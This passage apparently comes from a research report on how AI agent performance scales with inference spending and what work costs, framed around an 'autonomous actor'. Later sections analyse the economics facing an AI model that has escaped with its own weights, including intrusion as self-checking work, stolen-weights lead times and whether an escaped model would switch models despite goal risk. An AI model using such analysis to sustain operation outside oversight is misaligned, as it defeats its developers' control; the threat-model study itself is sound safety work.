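In the main experiment, each model attempted every task five times without feedback and five times with "oracle" feedback. Without feedback, the harness confirmed only that it had saved each answer. With feedback, it reported whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer had earned. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. An attempt ended when the model gave a fully correct answer with feedback on, used up its tokens, or kept repeating itself.

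The researchers compared success at the cap with success at the budget evaluators normally allow, using the upper end of the range where published budgets varied. The last column below divides each gain by the number of doublings between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget in tokens | Cap in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
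| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The total gain on TerminalBench looks small because its usual budget was already close to the cap, but it gained more per doubling than Humanity's Last Exam did. SWE-Bench Pro also had a large usual budget, and almost doubling it added next to nothing. Software work can still need millions of tokens, since AISI reports that performance across the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million. On SWE-Bench Pro, most of the improvement that money could buy had come by 16 million tokens.

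The averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are uncertain, at 11.7 ± 11.0 and 11.9 ± 10.4 points. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so each was worth more than eight points.

To judge whether a curve was still rising when the budget ran out, McFadyen and colleagues calculated the growth at the cap,

*g*<sub>cap</sub> = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

where *y* is the success rate at a given budget. This converts the gain from the last doubling into points per tenfold increase. A model that went from 60% at half the cap to 63% at the cap would have a growth of about 10 points per tenfold increase. The AISI example works out at about 18.

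A curve counted as flat if its growth was below 1. By that test, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks, as were all six on TerminalBench and three of five on The Last Ones. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, and Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, and later ones mostly kept improving. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

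However, a growth of 1 is a very low bar. It equals 0.3 points per doubling, so a model could pass on TerminalBench with one or two extra successes in 430 attempts. An evaluator looking for the limit of a model's ability would want to keep adding tokens for gains this small, but a buyer might not want to pay for an extra 5 million tokens on every attempt.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

Newer models generally gained more from large budgets than older ones. McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks, and reliability is how often its attempts at them succeed.

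A gain in reach is worth the most to a buyer because it makes success possible, at a finite cost, on tasks where no amount of spending worked before. Better efficiency lowers the cost of each attempt, and better reliability reduces the number of failed attempts the buyer pays for.

Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excludes The Last Ones because it is a single task. The estimated chance that a model could solve a task of average difficulty rose by 63 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest on FrontierMath, by 49 on capture-the-flag tasks and by only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

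Efficiency improved on four of the six benchmarks and did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. It improved most on the capture-the-flag tasks, where the newest models used about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. That figure measures each model on the tasks it could solve, which included harder tasks for the newer models. On the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the newest models used about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

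### Why more tokens stop helping

Money cannot help much if an agent has the wrong approach and doesn't know it. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents had to estimate redshifts, which astronomers use to work out how far away galaxies are. The score was *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. Without extra information about the task, agents scored −0.43 on a short budget and −0.71 on a long one, apparently because they pursued the wrong approach further. With partial information, the longer budget raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. With full instructions, every run matched the reference score on either budget.

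*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found something similar when agents tried to improve other AI models. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token use. The remaining 11 million tokens or so added 2.1 points. The agents spent the extra tokens refining their initial strategy and seldom found a better one.

Some agents stop before using their whole budget. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 665 runs by seven models on research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs the agent chose to stop, typically after about a third of its time. It tended to stop just after handing in work, whether or not that work was an improvement. Comparable runs that kept going gained another 4.8 points out of 100. By the paper's calculation, a harness that started a new run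 whenever the agent quit would have added 4.4 points. For an agent that stops early, a higher spending limit therefore adds no capability unless the harness also makes the agent use it.

Raising a model's reasoning effort has a similar limit. In *FutureSim* (2026), a test of forecasting world events, GPT-5.5 was more accurate at higher effort settings, except that the highest was no better than the one below it.

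### One long attempt or many short ones

Starting again is one way to escape a bad approach. An actor can spend its budget serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on several shorter ones. In the AISI example, the $10 that buys one attempt of 50 million tokens would also buy 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each. If each short attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be

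1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁵ = 72%,

more than twice the 30% for the long attempt.

A model that solves 5% of tasks on one attempt will solve 72% of them in 25 attempts only if every task has the same 5% chance on each attempt. But the 5% is an average that can include tasks the model never solves. If the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the other 19, it still solves only 5% of them with 25 attempts at each. If it solves a tenth of the tasks half the time and never solves the rest, it solves about 10% with 25 attempts at each.

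*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how much less repeated attempts help when problems vary in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them. The measured success rates for each problem imply 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model might not help much either. Llama and Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates.

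The pattern has a mathematical explanation. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured how coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once, grows with repeated attempts, and found steady gains over a wide range. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked why those gains were so slow. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a particular problem, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which falls very quickly. For *p* = 0.5, ten attempts all fail only about once in a thousand times. But if *p* varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the problems, the average failure rate after *k* attempts is

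∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1),

which is still 9% after ten attempts. The model quickly solves the easy problems, and later attempts go mostly to those with a tiny chance of success. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed on 128 MATH problems that success on each problem followed the fast curve while the average followed a slow one.

Attempts can also be too short. If breaking into a network takes at least 30 million tokens, 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each will all fail. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that used the whole budget with ten attempts that each used a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

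| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten became better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | About 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million tokens |

A question-and-answer task needs few tokens, so even a small budget covers ten full attempts. When work builds on earlier steps, each attempt has to run longer before starting over is worthwhile. Newer models also benefited less from splitting the budget across attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten attempts than with one.

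In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four agents for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up GPU programs. Each solution received a numerical score, and they compared these scores to calculate Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to 10 to 1 odds of having the better score.

Making ten times as many independent attempts adds exactly 400 points on this scale, provided every attempt is equally likely to be the best. If one side makes *n* attempts and the other makes *m*, the odds are *n* to *m* that the first side has the best one. At first, several of the agents gained more than 400 points from each tenfold increase in session length, because they learned from their earlier work. Later they all gained less, and from then on spending money on new sessions improved results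 more than spending it on longer ones.

For Kimi K2.7 on a packing problem, the changeover came at 38 million tokens, which suggested splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions. That split beat one long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning 82% of comparisons, and ten short sessions by 355 points, or 89%. But the changeover point differed from task to task, and Liu and colleagues had no way to predict it, so an autonomous actor would have to pay to measure it before knowing how best to split its budget.

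Unlike agents, leading human contestants gained more from later doublings of their time than from earlier ones in programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days. METR (2026) likewise expects agents' performance to level off sooner than people's on most tasks today, though it notes that this could change.

Agents can also work in parallel and share what they find. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested this on 12 tasks that an automatic scorer could grade, from formal proofs to finding a way to exploit a web browser. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model. When agents worked alone and the scorer picked the best result, 50 agents achieved at least 81% of the gain that 100 did. A simple model of chance explains why. If scores have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* and follow a normal distribution, the best of *N* attempts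 averages about

*μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *N*)

for large *N*. Ten attempts beat the mean by about 1.5 standard deviations, and 100 beat it by only 2.5.

Teams of ten agents with a shared message board had a much higher mean score than agents working alone. With a budget of 100 agents, the best of ten such teams scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 agents working alone. Giving each agent more time raised scores very little. On one task, the mean score rose from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12.

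Wang and colleagues also compared the Qwen teams with five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at equal total cost. The Qwen teams did better on four of eight tasks. On a task to formalise a mathematical proof, eight Qwen teams scored 52.0 and the five Sol agents scored 47.9. So an actor that can only run an open-weight model can sometimes match a leading closed one for the same money. All of these tasks had an automatic scorer, though, and without one the actor would have no reliable way to tell which team had done best.

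### Knowing whether an answer is right

Repeated attempts can be worth much less to an agent that can't recognise a success. In the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, letting a model submit more than one answer raised the share of successful attempts on all five main benchmarks, by between 6 and 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the increase was 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the increases were 16.0 and 12.7 points. This feedback had no statistically significant effect on final success on the other three benchmarks.

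Part of the reason may be that agents can get feedback on their own in some tasks, for example by running their code. On TerminalBench, the models needed 14 answers to reach 90% of the available gain without feedback and only 5 with it, though feedback did not significantly change how many attempts eventually succeeded.

These figures still overstate how well the models did without feedback. A model got credit if any of its submitted answers was correct, even though it had no way of knowing which one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. It made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro. The comparison of one attempt with ten uses the same generous rule. The large gain on HealthBench would therefore be hard to obtain in practice, because someone would have to pick out the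 best of ten medical answers.

An agent can use a checker to choose among its answers, but mistakes by the checker limit what more attempts can buy. Iyengar gives an exact formula. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *τ* the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. However many attempts the agent makes, the chance that the answer it finally chooses is correct cannot exceed

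*τp* / (*τp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

A generous assumption for the AISI example is that every task has the same 5% chance of being solved on each attempt. If the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, the agent submits a correct answer at most 51% of the time, however many attempts it makes. With 25 attempts, the figure is 47%, compared with 72% if the checker were perfect. Wrong answers are so much more common than right ones that a 5% error rate lets through about as many of each.

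Given many attempts at each MATH problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 98% of the problems at least once, but accuracy stayed near 43% when the final answer was chosen by majority vote. Using more AI judges to pick the answer doesn't necessarily help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted as correct by at least six of eight judges.

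Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested models on two sets of short programming exercises. They found that among answers that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models more often failed a much larger set of tests. Some of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with an infinite budget for repeated attempts. The models are old, but the argument depends on how often the checker accepts wrong answers, not on the models' age.

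### Which activities supply the signal

A model's answers on a benchmark can be checked because somebody already knows the correct ones, but an actor working in the world has to learn from the work itself whether it is right.

| Activity | What shows success | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in a formal language | A proof checker accepts the proof | The formal statement may not match the intended one |
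| Writing or repairing software | Tests pass | Tests cover only some cases |
| Breaking into a computer system | The intruder gains access | Failed attempts may alert defenders |
| Forecasting | The event happens or doesn't | The answer may take months |
| Trading | Profit or loss | Luck can look like skill, and mistakes lose money |
| Paid work for a client | The client accepts and pays | Feedback is slow, and bad work may end the contract |
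| Medical or legal advice | Often nothing | An error may never come to light |

AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own results. Extra computing power appeared to help most in coding, security and mathematics, where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes. AISI suspects the gains are weaker where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy. Formal proof comes closest to providing perfect feedback, but a proof earns money only if someone will pay for it.

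Success at computer intrusion rises steeply with spending, and an agent normally knows whether it has gained access, so it can keep trying without a human to grade its work. This combination is bad for safety. Failed attempts in the tests used up only tokens, but against a defended system they could end the operation, so the test curves probably overstate how much extra attempts would help there.

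In ordinary paid work, the agent usually has to judge quality before the client does. It can write its own tests, but if it has misunderstood the job, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best number of attempts when wrong answers that pass the tests do harm. Even with free computing power, that number was often below ten. When a wrong answer did more harm than a right one did good, the best number for a weak model was sometimes zero.

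## How the price changes with task length, model and time

The scaling curves in the previous section are for a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks, but both would change for an actor that operates for months. The tasks worth doing may take a person days instead of hours, and each new generation of models does the same tasks for less money.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and METR found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. These figures don't show whether the longer tasks are affordable, because METR gives its models large budgets to find the limit of their ability.

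### What an hour of work costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord calculated an hourly rate for AI agents in December 2025. He divided the cost of a task at a model's time horizon by the length of that horizon. An "hour" is an hour of human work, however long the model takes. He took the costs from a METR chart that shows the horizon each model reaches at different budgets.

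| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | About $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Cheapest point | $40 |
| o3 | Its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human software engineer | Cheapest point | $120 |

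The two GPT-5 rates imply a budget of about $10 for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour one, so a horizon 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. For o3, the full horizon cost about $525 per attempt, and half the attempts at that length fail.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest point and near their plateau. Ord saw "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If they are, models reach record horizons at prices few would pay, and an actor paying its costs from its earnings could not afford the longest tasks a model can do.

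Ord doubted his figures for o3 and GPT-5. METR had estimated the prices of the newer OpenAI models from those of o1, an older and expensive model, so the figures may be several times too high. Without o3 and GPT-5, little of the upward trend remains.

A reply to Ord raised the more basic objection that his method overstates the typical hourly cost, by an estimated 9 to 64 times depending on the model. The dollar figures on METR's chart are spending caps, and the chart counts any run that has not finished by the cap as a failure. A higher cap lets more of the very long tasks finish, which raises the estimated horizon. Above $10, most of GPT-5's gains came from tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Ord's method therefore divides a budget big enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of less than two hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of only $1.29.

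The reply used METR's records of individual runs to calculate the cost ratio, which is the cost of a model's work on a task divided by what a human would be paid for it. For tasks near each model's horizon, the ratio was around 3%, or $3.60 for each hour of work by a human paid $120 an hour, and it did not rise from one frontier model to the next. Capping the spending on each task hardly slowed progress. After 2024, the horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the cap was a quarter of the human cost, a thirty-second of it, or there was no cap.

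These figures have weaknesses of their own:

- The 3% covers successful runs only. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, a success at the horizon really costs about 6% of the human price. Including failures raised the ratio noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but barely changed it for most other models.
- At any given length, models probably succeed more often on the tasks that happen to be cheap.
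- METR recorded only total tokens for most runs, so the reply priced them at the average of the input and output prices. Agents mostly re-read cached text, which costs far less, so this probably overstates the cost of long runs.

None of these seems large enough to hide a steep rise, and the evidence about the trend favours the reply. The average cost is also the right figure for judging whether work pays. Ord's figures are still useful for estimating how much money an actor must be able to commit. An agent with $50 can't fund a $240 cap on every task, even if most of its runs would cost only $2.

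### Larger tasks and heavier spending

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two possible causes of a rising bill. Models may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a human did them, or they may be spending more relative to the human cost of the same task. Suppose one model spends $4 on a task that takes a human one hour, and its successor spends $32 on a task that takes a human eight hours. The bill has grown eightfold, but both models cost about 3% of what a human paid $120 an hour would cost. If the successor had needed $96, it would have cost 10% as much as the human.

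Only the second kind of growth runs out, because spending per task can't keep rising toward the human wage without eventually passing it. Redwood Research expects that, up to some task length, doubling the spending on a model will double the length of task it can do, as with a human, and that returns will be worse beyond that length. In fields where answers are easy to check, it suggests that doubling the task length might take eight times the computing power, which would quadruple the cost ratio. Its graphs illustrate the distinction with invented data, so they can't show which kind of growth has happened. METR's measurements show a flat cost ratio, which suggests that growth on software tasks has mostly come from larger tasks.

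Results differ on benchmarks made of short questions. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2026) combined benchmark results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond (PhD-level science questions), AIME-style mathematics and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). The questions stayed the same, so a human's fee for answering them would have stayed roughly the same, which makes this heavier spending by Redwood's definition.

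Gundlach and colleagues then estimated how much of the progress was associated with that spending by comparing how fast scores rose with and without holding cost fixed. On GPQA-Diamond, scores rose about half as fast at a fixed cost. The difference was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. The best models improved 12% faster than the cost-adjusted trend on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on AIME.

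The figure of one half comes from models that offered the best score for their price when they appeared. Among the seven models that set a new record on GPQA-Diamond, controlling for cost did not change the trend. But seven models are too few to separate the effect of time from the effect of spending, because spending rose over time. Reasoning models also arrived during this period, and they caused a large one-off increase in spending per question because they write out long chains of thought before answering.

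For an autonomous actor, the software results matter more than the science questions because they are closer to work someone would pay for. The longer software tasks look affordable on average, but how often agents fail at them remains a problem.

### How failure builds up over a long task

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If the agent's time horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

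*S*(*t*) = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>.

Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. This pattern can arise when a task consists of many steps in sequence and a failure at any step ruins the whole task.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of one hour, and each attempt at a task costs $10 for every hour the task would take a human. The agent finds out only at the end whether it has succeeded.

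| Task length | Chance of success | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Human at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | $10 | $20 | $120 |
| 2 hours | 25% | $20 | $80 | $240 |
| 4 hours | 6.25% | $40 | $640 | $480 |

The human's price grows in proportion to the length of the task, while the agent's grows exponentially. In this example, the two prices are equal at about 3.6 hours, and the agent is cheaper on shorter tasks. Making tokens ten times cheaper would move the crossing to 6.9 hours. Doubling the agent's time horizon at the same hourly price would move it slightly further, to 7.2 hours.

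The cost also depends heavily on when the agent discovers a mistake. If it can check its work after each hour and redo only the hour that failed, each hour takes two attempts on average, and the four-hour task costs $80 instead of $640. This is possible for software with good tests, but usually not for work that only the client can judge.

Under this model, an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its horizon. Ord calculates that it reaches 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its horizon, 90% on tasks a seventh as long and 99% on tasks a seventieth as long. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes. METR measured a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 80% success on tasks of 15 minutes, which roughly fits Ord's prediction.

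Human performance did not fit the constant failure rate model. In METR's data, humans succeeded on about half of tasks lasting 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours. The model predicts 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord puts this prediction at 6.25%, which is too high because he halves the success rate with each doubling of task length after three hours instead of squaring it. The gap between human performance and the model's prediction is therefore wider than he suggests.

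AI agents may not fit it either. Hamilton reanalysed the METR data in early 2026 with a more flexible curve,

*S*(*t*) = 2<sup>−(*t*/*h*)<sup>*κ*</sup></sup>,

which is the constant-rate model when *κ* = 1. A value below 1 implies a failure rate that falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the correction and wrote that agents probably don't have a half-life after all.

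The difference saves a lot of money on long tasks. With *κ* = 0.6, the agent in the example succeeds on 35% of two-hour tasks, at $57 per success, and 20% of four-hour tasks, at $197 per success. The four-hour task now costs less than half the human's $480. But the agent is less reliable on short tasks, succeeding on 74% of 15-minute tasks compared with 84% under a constant rate.

However, a curve like Hamilton's may reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as Ord had noted in a footnote, so it does not show that the failure rate falls within any single task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. It succeeds on 55% of one-hour tasks, 38% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. If the failure rate were constant overall, 55% success at one hour would imply 30% at two hours and 9% at four. The rate seems to fall only because the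 agent rarely completes the hard tasks at longer lengths, so nearly all its successes there are on easy ones.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that horizon curves alone can't distinguish these explanations and shows that repeated runs can help. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds (38% in the example). Both runs succeed less often than this predicts if failure rates fall during a task, and more often if they rise.

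Zhao applied the method to two releases of METR's data and found no evidence of falling rates. In the older release, the results for all five frontier models pointed to rates that rise as a task goes on. In the newer release, the results for nine of ten frontier models pointed the same way in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks whose lengths METR had measured by timing people rather than estimated.

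Even this comparison assumes that the first steps of a long task are no harder than those of a short one. Zhao tested this on chains of calculations with two small open-weight models, and the assumption failed in all four experiments. When gpt-oss-20b had to do 96 steps instead of 48, its accuracy on the first 48 fell by 31.5 points. About half of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, which the model had to consult at every step. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the effect may be quite different in agents' real work.

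A buyer can price a task from the observed success rate at its length without knowing which explanation is right, but how to handle failures depends on the explanation. If some tasks are simply hard, the agent should drop them early, and if long instructions make every step harder, it should work in short pieces. Zhao found some support for working in short pieces with the other model, Qwen3-8B. Given steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct result of step 24, the model made errors about as rarely as on the first 24 steps of a short task. In practice, something has to supply that correct intermediate result.

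### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

The longest tasks stay expensive, but results that AI first achieved a year ago become cheap to reproduce. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold a year. They track the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the full analysis, which starts in 2023.

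In their example, an OpenAI reasoning model of January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond for about 30 cents per question. (The article calls the model o3, but the one OpenAI released that month was o3-mini.) Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop. The average rate of 13-fold a year would give a drop of only about 47-fold over 18 months.

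How fast prices fall depends on the subject and on how recently models first reached a given score. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year in games. The price of a given score falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

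Other estimates range widely. Gundlach and colleagues find a 5- to 10-fold decline in price a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), published seven months before the newer estimate, gives very roughly the same range. In its example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. MIRI puts the median decline in the cost of running Artificial Analysis's general index at 73-fold a year. Its weighted average is 27-fold without one outlying group of models and 32,000-fold with it, so the method is very sensitive to a few expensive early models.

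The evidence is weakest for the kind of work an autonomous actor would do. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 4.7-fold annual price decline on SWE-bench Verified, but they had only 13 data points, and their uncertainty range runs from a 32-fold decline to a small increase. Multiple-choice questions may also overstate what cheap models can do. Epoch AI notes that distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model's answers, do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

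How much an actor benefits from falling prices depends on where its model runs. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold annual improvement to better algorithms (including better training) and a 30% annual fall in cost to better hardware. Much of the rest comes from competition between providers. In mathematics, for example, prices fell 11.7-fold a year across all the best-value models but only 4.7-fold among open-weight ones, where many companies can host the same model and margins are already thin. An actor that buys tokens through an API benefits from all three, but one that runs a model on rented machines gains nothing from shrinking provider margins because it never paid them.

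### What more inference cannot replace

An actor stuck with an older model could try to make up the difference by letting it work longer. Within one generation of models, computing power spent on using a model (inference) can substitute for computing power spent on training it, at a roughly known rate. MIRI estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). Earlier work by Villalobos and Atkinson put the increase at between 10 and 100 times.

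MIRI's own example implies a lower price. In it, models matched the GPQA-Diamond score of models trained with ten times the computing power by using 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million instead of 111,300). The cost in dollars may rise by less, because a model trained with less computing power is usually smaller and its tokens cost less to produce. If a tenth of the training computing power means roughly a third of the size, as a common rule of thumb suggests, 14 times as many tokens would cost only about 4.5 times as much.

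Extra inference can make up for less training compute only over a limited range. At a rate of 25 times the inference for each tenfold gap in training compute, making up a thousandfold gap would take more than 15,000 times the inference, and performance would level off long before that. MIRI found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every token budget it examined.

The exchange rate also varies with the task. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger had about nine times as much training. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller. On tau2-bench, where agents deal with simulated customers, the smaller model gained more per token. The larger model's advantage was generally greater on harder benchmarks, so extra inference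 is a poorer substitute for training on the hard tasks where an older model is weakest.

For some tasks there is no exchange rate. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, has enabled models to do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference. Many of METR's longer tasks are in this group. Epoch also expects that models below a certain size can't be capable general agents, however well developers train them.

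An actor with enough computing power could train its model further instead of running it longer, but that looks like poor value for tasks the model can already solve with a longer run. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers his estimate shaky because it rests on a few points from charts without numbers on the horizontal axis, and because training methods have since improved. It agrees that buying more inference is often more efficient when that is enough to solve the task.

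### Changing models instead of spending more

A model that escapes with its own weights keeps the same ability. Its running costs still fall as hardware gets cheaper, and better software for running models may reduce them further. But it does not benefit from the better training that lets newer, smaller models do the same work. The table compares this model with an actor that always switches to the cheapest model able to do the task, for a task that costs $100 today. It uses the 30% annual fall in hardware costs for the escaped model and two of the estimates above for the actor that switches.

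| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, cheaper hardware | $100 | $70 | $49 |
| Newer models, price falls 5-fold a year | $100 | $20 | $4 |
| Newer models, price falls 13-fold a year | $100 | $8 | $0.60 |

An escaped model that refused to switch to a newer model would soon be competing for paid work against agents with a fraction of its costs. Spending more on itself would make this worse, because it would gain little capability from the extra money, while newer models would get more capability for the same amount.

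For an actor that providers refuse to serve, the replacement has to be an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

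These gaps are typical of the past two years. By the same measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Epoch AI, which uses its own index of many benchmarks, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

Open models' lag behind closed models may be longer in real work. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks at an earlier date and found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and closed models seem to hold up better on unseen questions.

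The replacement is also inexpensive to use. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) gives Moonshot's API price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and a quarter of the price of Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

Stolen weights therefore stay ahead of freely available ones for months rather than years. The lead could be longer if the model escaped before its developer released it, because Raschka measures from the day a closed model becomes public, and laboratories may have had equally capable models in private for some time before that. A temporary lead may also be enough for an actor that needs it for a single harmful operation.

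If an escaped model pursuing its own aim switched to a newer model, it would hand its money and accounts to a model that might not share that aim. Prices don't capture this risk, and a human who runs an agent for profit can switch models freely. The escaped model could instead keep its own weights for important decisions and give routine work to the newer model, but it would then have to pay for hardware that can run both.

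## What it costs to run a model on rented hardware

An actor that runs its own model must rent chips with enough memory to hold all the weights. It also needs disk space and a way to copy the weights onto the machine. The small server that an API agent needs is much cheaper. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%* lists the rates that the cloud company Nebius introduced in October 2026. At those rates, a server with two virtual processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory costs about $48 a month.

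### Memory sets the minimum

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters times the space each one takes up. Training commonly uses two bytes per parameter, and developers can shrink that to one or half a byte, usually with some loss of accuracy. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model that Air and colleagues ran takes up about 119 gigabytes (GB), or roughly one byte per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs two.

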